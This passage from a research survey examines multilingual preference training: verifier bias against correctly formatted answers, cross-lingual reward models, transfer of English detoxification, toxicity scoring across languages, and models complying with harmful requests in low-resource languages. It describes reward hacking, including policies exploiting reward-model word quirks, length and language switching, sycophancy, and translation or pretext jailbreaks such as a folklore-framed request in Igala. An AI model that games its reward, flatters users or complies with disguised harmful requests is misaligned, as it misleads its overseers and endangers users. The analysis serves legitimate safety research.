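French lost the largest share of its correct answers in both models, although it is one of the world's best-resourced languages. This share is only a rough measure of hacking, because a policy can drift into English without exploiting the detector, and the detector may mistake a short French line for another language more easily than a line in Thai script. The simpler method also did badly in French with the 4B model. Still, if hacking increased as data became scarcer, Thai should have lost the largest share.

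### Correct answers that earn no reward

Some automatic rewards make the opposite error and give nothing to a good answer. In mathematics, a simple rule can reward the policy only when the text of its final answer is identical to that of the correct one. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, measured how often such a rule rejects correct answers. They gave three models the same 80 problems in English, Japanese and Chinese and sampled eight answers to each. They counted an answer as correct if it passed a more tolerant checker, which recognises different ways of writing the same number.

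| Model | Correct English answers rejected | Correct Japanese answers rejected | Correct Chinese answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Qwen3 8B had a strikingly high rejection rate in Japanese, but the other two models had their highest rejection rates in English. Formatting caused the rejections. Qwen3 8B put the number in angle brackets in 307 of its 308 rejected Japanese answers, writing "<18>" where the rule expected "18". Most of the other two models' rejected English answers were rejected for bold type or mathematical markup. Removing everything except digits would have let the rule accept about 95% of the rejected Japanese answers.

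A second test confirmed this explanation. When the prompt asked for a bare number, the rule's error rate was almost the same across languages, and the remaining difference fell to zero after training on the answer format. The model was still 15 points less accurate in Japanese than in English, so the rule's errors and the model's weaker Japanese were separate problems.

The rule never accepted a wrong answer in the main test, so there was nothing to hack. It could still weaken the training signal by rejecting correct answers. Qwen3 8B solved 75% of the Japanese problems, but the rule rejected 64.2% of those correct answers, so only about 27% of all its answers would have earned a reward. If a few correct answers to a problem lacked brackets, training would favour them, and the policy would learn to omit brackets, which is harmless. If all the correct answers had brackets, every answer would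 earn zero, and the policy would learn nothing from that problem. In one training run with Qwen3 4B, the answers within each group all earned the same reward at all five recorded steps.

Training does not necessarily remove the bias either. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on a small mixed set of problems rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, while the gap between languages in the rule's error rate grew from 41.7 to 50 percentage points. With only 68 answers for each version of the model, the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the bias shrank.

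A toxicity reward that penalises harmless mentions of minorities has a similar flaw, but a policy can exploit that one by not mentioning minorities. The formatting flaw is easier to fix because a rule can normalise numbers without interpreting the text.

### Reward models from another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu and colleagues trained reward models on preference data in one language and used them to align models in others, for summarization and open-ended dialogue. In the best cases, people preferred the aligned model to the unaligned one more than 70% of the time. A reward model from another language sometimes produced a better model than one from the same language. We would expect the opposite if reward models were easier to exploit in languages they were not trained on.

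Their proposed explanation is that a policy can't easily exploit quirks tied to the words of another language. Suppose a reward model trained on English summaries has learned to overrate the word "overall". An English policy can raise its score by starting every summary with it. A policy that writes only in Spanish can't use the English word, and the Spanish equivalent may not have the same effect on the score. The difference in language would then protect against overoptimization, while what the reward model had learned about quality in general would still carry over.

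To support this, Wu and colleagues tested how well word counts alone predict the scores. They report that word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.65) when the reward model came from the same language and 63% (R² = 0.63) when it came from another.

The difference is in the expected direction, but it is far too small to support the explanation. A score can also depend on word choice for good reasons, because better summaries may use more precise words. The comparison concerns the reward model's scores, so it doesn't show that any policy exploited particular words. A more direct test would track which words became more common during training and ask native speakers whether the output had improved.

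Another possible reason for the good results is that the preference data in the other language may have been larger or more consistent. Hong and colleagues found that English reward models often beat those trained on translated comparisons, which shows how much such differences can matter. If better data explains the results, a reward model from another language could be just as easy to exploit but judge quality more accurately from the start.

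The proposed protection would also cover only some kinds of hacking. Length, lists and blanket refusals raise scores without depending on any particular word, so a policy could exploit them in any language. Wu and colleagues' explanation also requires the policy to keep writing in the language of the prompt. The policy that answered medical questions in Chinese avoided the language barrier by switching languages.

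Relying less on words can also make a reward model worse at detecting toxicity. A model that detects abuse mainly from English slurs would give a policy writing in Spanish few English quirks to exploit, but it would also fail to penalise many Spanish slurs. The policy might then hack the reward less but remain more toxic.

Even so, the experiments are good evidence against the claim that reward hacking must always be worse when the preference data is in another language. If it were, we would not expect a reward model trained on such data to match one trained on data in the same language, let alone beat it. Shen and colleagues' results on harmful requests also don't fit the expected pattern, since reinforcement learning did slightly more harm in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

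### Sycophancy across languages

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim. RLHF can encourage it if the reward model overrates agreement. If a model is more sycophantic in one language than in another, the cause could be worse reward hacking or weaker safety training in that language.

Suppose that after RLHF, a model accepts false claims 20% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Swahili. If the Swahili rate was 15% before RLHF and rose because the reward model scored agreement higher, the model has hacked the reward. If both rates were 40% before RLHF, training taught the model to correct users in English but had no effect in Swahili. The final rates would be the same in both cases, but the fixes would differ. In the first case, developers would need to correct the reward model's bias toward agreement or stop training earlier.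 In the second, they would need more training that affects the model's behavior in Swahili, and stopping earlier would not help.

To distinguish reward hacking from behavior left over from pretraining, researchers would have to measure sycophancy before and after RLHF in each language and check how the reward model scores answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. They would need similar tests for toxicity, because a model that writes more abuse in Swahili than in English may have learned to exploit its reward, or it may have retained behavior from pretraining that RLHF removed only in English.

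## Does detoxification learned in English carry over to other languages?

Much of the detoxification learned in English carries over to other languages, at least for toxic continuations in well-resourced ones. Li and colleagues trained six models with DPO on English preference pairs alone and compared their toxicity in 17 languages before and after training. The share of prompts for which mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Studies of African languages found much weaker carry-over, but they tested whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they produce toxic continuations.

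Li and colleagues trained on the 24,576 preference pairs that Lee and colleagues had used on GPT-2. They avoided larger preference datasets, which also reward helpfulness and accuracy, so that training for those qualities would not confound the result. The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a multilingual set of about 1,000 prompts. Some are professional translations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and others were written to elicit abuse specific to one culture.

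| Model | Toxicity probability | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 0.121 → 0.028 | 18.7 → 23.7 | 82.5% → 80.7% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 0.122 → 0.033 | 18.6 → 25.4 | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 0.139 → 0.054 | 19.1 → 21.6 | 81.0% → 81.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 0.142 → 0.061 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 80.1% → 75.6% |
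| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 0.184 → 0.063 | 16.3 → 19.9 | 80.3% → 74.3% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 0.150 → 0.062 | 15.8 → 18.3 | 78.1% → 66.0% |

The figures are averages over all 17 languages, including English, but English can't account for the result. Even if mGPT's toxicity probability in English had fallen to zero, the average for the other 16 languages would be only about 4.1%.

The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved less than the small ones, and Li and colleagues think the training method is the reason. They updated every weight in the small models, but in the large ones they used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here under 2% of the total. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B both ways for the same number of steps, the QLoRA version stayed more toxic. The two Llama models were pretrained mostly on English text, yet their toxicity probability across the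 17 languages fell by more than half.

### Costs in fluency and variety

Perplexity rose by 13% to 37%, which suggests that the text became less fluent. Li and colleagues measured it by having a separate multilingual model predict each continuation from its prompt. Part of the increase may be harmless, because about 40% of the prompts contain toxic words and the most predictable way to continue an insult is often another insult. A model that changes the subject therefore gets a worse score even if its sentence is good. Larger training steps lowered toxicity further but also raised perplexity.

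Variety fell mainly in the Llama and Aya models. In Aya-23, the share of distinct word pairs dropped from 78% to 66%. Less variety can by itself lower a model's toxicity probability, but it can't explain the whole improvement, since average toxicity also fell by 57–77%.

Li and colleagues used three multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese to check whether training had damaged BLOOM 7.1B's other abilities. No score changed by more than 0.7 points. However, the model had scored only 27% to 38% on two of the tests, where guessing gets about 25%, so those scores had little room to fall.

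### Toxic neurons that respond to many languages

DPO on English can affect Spanish or Korean because a multilingual model uses the same neurons for all its languages. Li and colleagues used an English probe to look for toxic neurons in mGPT, much as Lee and colleagues had in GPT-2. Of the 100 value vectors closest to the probe's toxic direction, they kept the 36 whose neurons were active while the model continued toxic English prompts. mGPT has 196,608 value vectors, one per neuron.

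Many of the 36 value vectors promote related words in several languages at once. One makes sexual terms more likely in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian. The key vectors are multilingual too. Before DPO training, toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages activated these neurons, although the researchers had found them using only English. After training, the activations were lower in every language.

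To test whether the neurons cause toxic output, Li and colleagues lowered the activations of all 36, without any training. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content turned continuations of "I want to" from harmless to obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

These edits show that the neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO works mainly through them. In English, Yang and colleagues traced only a minor part of DPO's effect to lower activation in toxic neurons. Li and colleagues may have lowered the 36 activations more than DPO did. They also found no clear theme in the words that at least 13 of the 36 neurons promote. Setting the activations to their exact values after DPO, as Yang and colleagues did in English, would show how much of DPO's effect in other languages these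 neurons account for.

### Which languages benefit least

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues suspected that mGPT's representations of these languages are less similar to those of English, so a change learned in English has less effect on them.

Li and colleagues measured the similarity with a task called sentence retrieval. A researcher takes the model's internal representation of, say, a Korean sentence and finds the most similar one among those of a set of English sentences. The retrieval succeeds if the match is the correct translation. They used 200 toxic prompts in each language and averaged the accuracy over all of mGPT's layers.

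Languages with higher retrieval accuracy also had larger percentage falls in expected maximum toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. Retrieval accuracy accounts for 54% of the variation between languages. The correlation was 0.59 in BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 in Llama 2. In mGPT, seven western European languages did best on both measures, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in the pretraining data, had the smallest falls in toxicity. Czech uses the Latin alphabet, so a different script can't be the only obstacle.

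The correlation doesn't establish that similar representations cause the carry-over, because more pretraining text could improve both. It may still help developers predict carry-over in a language that no toxicity scorer supports, since they can test sentence retrieval using only translated sentences. But predicting carry-over in Hausa this way would extend the correlation well beyond the languages in the experiment. Li and colleagues expect the carry-over to be weaker in low-resource languages, but they could not test this because they relied on Perspective API.

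They also did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity fell. RTP-LX contains prompts written to provoke it, but average toxicity across all prompts could fall even if toxicity on those prompts did not. Because DPO has no separate reward model, the experiment can't show whether a policy writing in other languages would learn to exploit a reward model trained on English.

### Is toxicity higher where resources are fewer?

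A large reduction in toxicity can still leave a model more toxic in one language than in another. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 62 models in the 17 languages that Perspective API supported. The researchers collected 425,000 prompts, 25,000 per language, mostly by cutting web documents in half. Each model generated ten continuations for each of 5,000 prompts per language.

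For models trained to work in many languages, they grouped the results by Joshi and colleagues' classes of resources. All the languages are in classes 3 to 5, so "fewest resources" here means class 3, which includes Indonesian. The table gives average toxicity:

| Model | Most resources (class 5) | Class 4 | Fewest resources (class 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
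| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity falls as resources increase, but their results show a weaker pattern. The class 3 figure is the highest for every model, but three of the four BLOOMZ models, including the one in the table, were less toxic in class 4 languages than in class 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation hardly varied, at 26.4%, 28.7% and 27.1%. The multilingual models wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech, and were least toxic in Russian and Dutch, which are not in the best-resourced class.

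The study compared finished models, which may have been more toxic in Hindi from the start. Its results are therefore compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who found large reductions in toxicity across languages, although the final levels differed.

Jain and colleagues tested two chat models built on Gemma 7B, both trained with English-only preference data. The model trained on AI preferences was less toxic in English, while the one trained on human preferences was less toxic in the other languages. Choosing the model that was less toxic in English would therefore have meant choosing the more toxic one for speakers of the other languages. However, the models came from different developers and differed in more than their preference data, so the source of the preferences may not explain the result.

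### Comparing toxicity scores across languages

Small gaps between languages, such as those in the table, may come from the scorer. Perspective API is biased against German, for example, so German text that scores 0.22 may be less toxic than English text with the same score.

Comparing a model's scores before and after training avoids only part of this problem. Suppose a scorer adds 0.15 to every text in one language. A model whose worst continuations score 0.50 before training and 0.15 afterwards has improved by 70% in English. In the other language, the same continuations would score 0.65 and 0.30, so the same fall of 0.35 would be an improvement of only 54%. Li and colleagues used percentage falls to relate toxicity to sentence retrieval, so differences in how the scorer rates each language could have affected that correlation. German was nevertheless among the languages with the largest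 falls.

RTP-LX uses translated prompts, so models get much the same content in each language, which makes comparisons easier. But translation can soften an insult or make it meaningless, and Jain and colleagues argue that this leads researchers to underestimate toxicity. In their tests, models wrote more toxic text in response to the web prompts than to RTP-LX. However, the web prompts were also much longer, averaging about 400 tokens, which may explain the difference.

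Web prompts are harder to match across languages. Jain and colleagues took equal numbers of documents from four levels of toxicity in each language, but they set the levels with Perspective API. If it scores German too high, the German prompts are milder than the English ones at the same level. For nine languages, including Czech, French and Korean, they found too little toxic text, because the compilers of one of their web collections had removed pages containing words on a list of obscenities. They filled the gap with about 70,000 machine-translated prompts. The scores of the originals and the translations correlated at 0.73, so translation kept much of the toxicity but changed many individual scores.

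Translating every text into English and scoring it there might put all languages on a common scale. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on human-labelled toxic and harmless texts in 17 languages. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

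The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best original-language classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifier had been trained on a different kind of text from the test. When it had been trained on the same kind of text, which is possible for few languages, translation won in only three of seven. For low-resource languages, an ordinary classifier was better than a large language model at rating the translated text in six of seven cases.

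Translation helped most in languages with more text and better translation systems, so it is least useful for the languages that most need a new scorer. Language models used as translators sometimes refused to translate abusive text because of their safety training. Dropping those refusals from the results would remove some of the most toxic examples.

Bell and colleagues' results also can't establish that a score means the same in every language, because AUC depends only on the order of scores within one language. Adding 0.15 to every Hindi score would leave the AUC unchanged but push many more texts over the usual threshold of 0.5. To put languages on the same scale, researchers would need to have speakers of each language rate comparable texts, then check that equal ratings get equal scores.

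### Fine-tuning on 300 neutral sentences

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, appear to contradict Li and colleagues. They tested 504 combinations of model, language and training method, and report that training in English carried over poorly to Chinese and Hindi. But they used supervised fine-tuning, training the model in each run on just 300 neutral sentences in one language. They then asked it to complete toxic sentences in nine languages.

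The table shows how average toxicity changed in Aya Expanse 8B, on a scale from 0 to 100. A minus sign means the model became less toxic. Before training, it scored 30.3 in English, 27.7 in Hindi and 22.4 in Chinese.

| Trained on | Tested in English | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Hindi | Tested in Chinese | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1.8 | +1.4 | −3.3 | +12.9 | +2.2 |
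| Spanish | −16.8 | −8.4 | −16.2 | −7.9 | −9.8 |
| German | −12.8 | −8.4 | −17.2 | −11.4 | −8.9 |
| Hindi | +16.9 | +8.1 | +6.8 | +14.6 | +8.4 |
| Chinese | +14.7 | +5.0 | +1.1 | +15.3 | +7.4 |

As Beniwal and colleagues write, English training made the model much more toxic in Chinese. But their description of Hindi does not match the table, at least for this model. English training reduced toxicity in Hindi by 3.3 points, more than in any of the other eight languages.

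The more serious problem is that the method often failed even within a single language. Training on neutral Chinese sentences raised toxicity in Chinese by 15 points. Training on English sentences barely lowered toxicity in English, while training on Spanish ones lowered it about nine times as much. Results from a method this weak within one language can't show how well a successful method would carry over to others. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to shared scripts and to each language's share of the pretraining data, but the English sentences did little even though English has the same alphabet as Spanish and German and plenty of pretraining text.

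They also tested Aya-23 8B, one of the models that Li and colleagues trained with DPO. English fine-tuning lowered its toxicity by 2.8 points on average, while Li and colleagues' DPO on English pairs lowered it by 8.8 points on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the prompts and languages differed. Li and colleagues also used about 80 times as many training examples, each of which included a toxic continuation for the model to avoid. The contrast suggests that the amount and kind of training matter at least as much as its language.

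Beniwal and colleagues tested toxic continuations in nine languages, including Amharic, and such tests are rare for low-resource languages. However, they scored the continuations with Perspective API, which does not list Amharic or Ukrainian among its supported languages, so the scores for both are doubtful.

### Refusing harmful requests in African languages

Research on harmful compliance has a longer record of failures outside English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2023 attack on GPT-4 that consisted of translating harmful requests. It succeeded 79% of the time with low-resource languages and less than 15% with high-resource ones. Shen and colleagues' early comparison with GPT-4 found the same general pattern. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, but two studies from 2026 report that the problem persists in other models.

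Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests per language. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. In one case, the model explained in Igala how to prepare potentially lethal substances because the request was framed as a question about folklore.

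Three features of the design make these rates unreliable:

- The English requests were blunt, such as how to kill someone without getting caught. The others used role-play, history or traditional medicine as a pretext. Faruna acknowledges that such framing also makes the model more compliant in English, so the gap mixes the effect of the language with that of the pretext.
- A program identified refusals by looking for English phrases such as "I cannot". It would count a refusal written entirely in Yoruba as compliance, unless the answer was very short.
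- With 14 requests, one answer changes a rate by 7 points. The gap between Yoruba and Igala amounts to about three answers.

Faruna also miscalculates the paper's summary measure, the share of English refusals lost in another language. The reported value for Igala is 0.55, but the formula gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The published values are the English refusal rate minus the other language's rate. Individual cases show that the model sometimes complied in these languages, but the study can't establish how much less safe it was than in English.

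In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests, then wrote a second version of each that sounded natural in their own culture.

The method assumes that a model's internal state moves in a particular direction when it reads a request that it ought to refuse. To find this direction in English, Oppong and colleagues averaged the model's states over harmful requests and subtracted the average over safe ones. Call the result *r*. They did the same in each African language ℓ and calculated how much of the English signal was left:

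$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose *r* is (4, 0) in English and (0.4, 3) in Hausa. The retained share is 1.6/16, or 10%. The Hausa vector is fairly long, so the model still distinguishes harmful from safe requests in Hausa, but mostly in a direction unrelated to refusal in English. A negative share would mean that harmful requests moved the state slightly in the opposite direction to refusal in English.

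The table gives the results for the literal translations, measured at layer 16:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

All twelve shares except Swahili in Llama are below 10%, and half are negative. The versions adapted to local culture gave results within about 3 points of those from the literal versions, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the loss. Oppong and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2025 report that models represent refusal in much the same way across languages.

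It is less certain that these hidden states explain the models' behaviour. Native speakers who read the answers found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other African languages, which fits the table. But the researchers also calculated the probability that a model would start its answer with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. Averaged over the models, this was 3.6% for Hausa and only 0.2% for Swahili, even though Hausa had kept almost none of the English signal. The measure is a rough guide to behaviour because it misses refusals worded differently, but the mismatch is still a reason for caution.

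Some failures also had little to do with safety. The models repeated the prompt, switched to other languages or produced broken Amharic script, which may reflect poor comprehension of the request. But Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so poor comprehension can't explain every failure. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest experiments that edit the hidden states to see whether refusals return.

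### Do the findings conflict?

The studies mostly measured different behaviour in different languages:

| | Well-resourced languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | Li and colleagues found large reductions after training on English alone. | Beniwal and colleagues tested Amharic, but with an unsuitable scorer. |
| Harmful compliance | The 2023 attack on GPT-4 succeeded less than 15% of the time. | Models often complied or had only a weak internal signal to refuse. |

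People usually compare the top left of this table with the bottom right. Those results differ in both task and language, so they can't show which matters more. GPT-4 responded differently to the same attack in different languages, which suggests that language matters even when the task stays the same. Li and colleagues cite evidence that the task matters too, since earlier work found that safeguards against malicious instructions carried over poorly even to Chinese.

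Avoiding toxic text should plausibly carry over to other languages more easily than refusing harmful requests, because it often only requires making abusive words less likely, while refusal depends on recognising what a request is for. For example, a request for poison that mentions only herbs and an unwanted guest contains no abusive word to activate a neuron shared across languages.

Toxicity scorers and broader safety classifiers catch different problems. On English text, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of Perspective API and those of Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for many kinds of unsafe content. Perspective was better at detecting slurs and open hatred, while Llama Guard caught subtler unsafe text. Lemofouet and colleagues mention a model that, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A toxicity scorer would probably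 miss that answer too.

The studies also differ in how much they show about the effect of English preference data. Li and colleagues controlled the training, so they know that the improvement came from English pairs. Faruna tested models as released by their developers, as did Oppong and colleagues. Poor refusals in Hausa could mean that English safety training did not carry over, that the model knew too little Hausa for any training to work, or both. Oppong and colleagues wanted to include a language with moderate resources and known safety training as a control, but found no suitable one for models of this size.

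The results do agree that the carry-over depends on how similarly a model represents the two languages. Toxicity fell most in languages where sentence retrieval worked best, and the refusal signal was weakest in languages that most models learn little about. English DPO should therefore reduce toxic continuations less in Hausa than in Spanish. The reduction may still be worthwhile, since toxicity fell even in mGPT's weakest languages. Llama's result for Swahili also suggests that a low-resource language can share more with English in one model than in another.

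Researchers could test this by training one model on English preference pairs that penalize toxic continuations and another on English pairs that penalize harmful compliance, then testing both in Spanish, Hindi, Swahili and Hausa. Native speakers would have to judge the output, because Perspective API covers neither Swahili nor Hausa. They would also need to count answers that make no sense, since a model may seem less toxic than a more fluent one only because its Hausa is too poor to form a convincing insult.

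## Does preference data in more languages close the gap?

Preference data in more languages usually improves a model's answers in those languages, and often in languages the data leaves out. It doesn't reliably close the gap with English, because English answers tend to improve as well, sometimes by more. Most of the experiments measured general quality or refusals of harmful requests. Only the Singlish experiment below scored the toxicity of the models' output.

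If the gap exists because too much of the preference data is in English, replacing some English comparisons with comparisons in other languages should narrow the gap for those languages. The fairest test of this keeps the total number of comparisons fixed and changes only their languages.

### The same amount of data in more languages

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, ran this test on Aya 23 8B, a model with supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages but no preference training. They built the comparisons in three steps:

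1. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages.
2. They collected two answers to each prompt. Command R+, a multilingual model, answered in the language of the prompt. Command, which works mainly in English, answered in English, and they translated its answer.
3. A reward model picked the better answer. In a separate check, it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.9% of English pairs and on an average of 87.3% across the 23 languages.

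Three versions of the model were trained on 50,000 comparisons each, one in English alone, one in five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) and one in all 23 languages. A fourth version used 230,000 comparisons in all 23. Each version was trained separately with DPO and with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. RLOO samples two answers to each prompt and reinforces the one with the higher score.

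GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 200 prompts per language. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The average includes English.

| Training data | DPO, English | DPO, average | RLOO, English | RLOO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 18.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
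| 23 languages, 50,000 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 26.5 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

The DPO results partly fit the diagnosis. English data helped English far more than it helped the average language, and spreading the same number of comparisons over 23 languages removed that advantage. But spreading the data also cut English's gain by more than half, and English's advantage returned when every language had more data.

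The RLOO results fit less well with the idea that the gap comes from a shortage of comparisons in particular languages. Training on English alone gave English little advantage, and replacing four-fifths of the English comparisons with other languages seemed to improve results in English too, which such a shortage can't explain. However, with 200 prompts, each English figure has a standard error of about 6 points.

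Languages outside the training data also benefited. After RLOO on five languages, the model won 54.9% of comparisons in the other 18 and lost 35.5%. After RLOO on English alone, it won 46.3% and lost 39.3% in the other 22. With DPO, the extra languages made almost no difference to the win rate in unseen languages (42.9% and 43.3%). This benefit therefore depended on the training method as well as the data.

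The largest RLOO run became much worse after half a pass through its data. Dang and colleagues suspect overoptimization, because more languages and prompts gave the policy more chances to find the reward model's errors. But the number of languages may not be the cause, because the smaller runs may have ended before the same decline began. They stopped after 100,000 prompts (two passes through 50,000), while the largest run had reached 115,000 (half of 230,000) when it got worse.

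None of these tests measured toxicity, and the main set of prompts avoided culturally specific subjects. The gains therefore don't show whether a model had learned to avoid insults in Turkish or Vietnamese.

### Objections to translated comparisons

Translation is the cheapest way to get preference data in a new language, but it often produces unnatural phrasing, called translationese, which a policy may learn to imitate. Dang and colleagues also say that translating the same pairs into every language adds little variety. They point out that models without any preference training later outperformed those from Okapi, an earlier multilingual project that relied on translated data. The two sets of models differed in other ways too, so translation may not be the cause.

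Dang and colleagues tried to use translationese as a training signal. In their data, the translated answer was the worse one 91% of the time, so training steered the policy away from translationese. But this means the label on most non-English pairs also shows which answer was translated. A policy could learn from such pairs to sound more natural without learning much about what makes an answer helpful or harmful.

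Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts came disproportionately from Western users, and a Turkish translation of an American prompt is unlikely to contain a Turkish slur.

### English judgement as the teacher

Two methods use a model's own judgements in English to train it in other languages. If they work, developers may not need to collect many preference comparisons in each language.

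Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, first measured how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. For a prompt *x*, they define the reward gap as

$$\frac{1}{|y_{\text{safe}}|}\log \pi(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_{\text{unsafe}}|}\log \pi(y_{\text{unsafe}}\mid x)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, which means that a typical token of the safe answer was about five times as probable as one of the unsafe answer. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, a difference of only about 5%. Harmful requests succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

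MPO tries to give the other languages the same gap as English:

1. Take 100 English pairs of safe and unsafe answers and machine-translate them into each target language.
2. Measure the original model's reward gap on each English pair.
3. Train the model so that its gap on the translated pair, multiplied by a constant, matches the English one.
4. During this training, penalise changes in the model's internal state on English prompts, to protect its English.

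The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on MultiJail, a set of 315 requests translated by hand. An irrelevant answer counts as a success for the attacker, so a model can't score as safe by writing nonsense.

| Llama 3.1 8B | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 20% | 52% | 17% | 50% | 38% |
| DPO on the same pairs | 6% | 3% | 16% | 3% | 23% | 37% |
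| MPO | 2% | 1% | 5% | 2% | 12% | 11% |

Ordinary DPO on translated pairs worked well in every language except Swahili. On a second benchmark, AdvBench-X, it also helped in Swahili, cutting the attack success rate from 49% to 18%, compared with 5% for MPO. Training on translated pairs can therefore reduce harmful compliance even in a low-resource language, but the benefit varies with the benchmark.

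The quality of the teaching signal mattered more than the amount of data. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap as the target instead of the English gap, the average success rate rose from 31.9% before training to 44.5%. Increasing the number of pairs from 100 to 400 per language brought diminishing returns, and some of the standard methods performed worse. These results suggest that more comparisons of the same kind are not the main thing the other languages need.

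MPO had little effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation. Those tests would reveal a model that refused everything, but not one that refused harmless questions about medicines or knives. The method also treats safety rules as the same everywhere. If the English model doesn't recognise a caste-based slur, its reward gap can't train a model to avoid that slur in another language.

### Scoring foreign answers against English prompts

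The second method, from Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, uses the reward implied by a DPO-trained model. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through DPO in English only, and repeated four steps twice:

1. The model writes ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in every training language.
2. The implied reward scores each answer as a response to the *English* version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply in the target language.
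3. A penalty for length lowers the scores of long answers.
4. DPO trains the model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

Only the answer is then in a language that the preference training did not cover. To check the scores, the researchers took 100 pairs per language and counted how often each scoring method agreed with GPT-4o about the better answer:

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
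|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 71% | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Prompt and answer in the target language | 71% | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 71% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Reward model trained on multilingual comparisons | 65% | 62% | 61% | 62% | 63% |

The English-based scores were about as accurate as those of a reward model trained on real multilingual comparisons. However, the test favours the English-based method because each pair consisted of the responses that method had scored highest and lowest, which it was most likely to distinguish clearly.

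Translating the answers into English made the scores no better than guessing. Bell and colleagues found that translation often helped toxicity classifiers, but detecting toxicity is a different task. A rough translation may preserve an insult but hide which of two ordinary answers is better written. Yang and colleagues also translated with a language model, which they suspect distorted the answers.

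In a separate run with lower-resource languages, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose in every language:

| | English | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.4% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| After two rounds | 32.1% | 29.6% | 14.1% | 6.3% |

Thai kept pace with English, but the gap between English and Swahili grew from 14 points to 26. Both win rates nearly doubled, but Swahili started lower, so it gained far fewer points. One likely reason is that the method can only choose among answers the model already writes, and even the best of ten Swahili answers may be poor.

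The method also needed protection against reward hacking. In the main experiment with five European languages, leaving out the length penalty made answers 22% longer after one round. The length-adjusted win rate was 14.3% without the penalty and 16.5% with it.

### Choosing between a model's own answers

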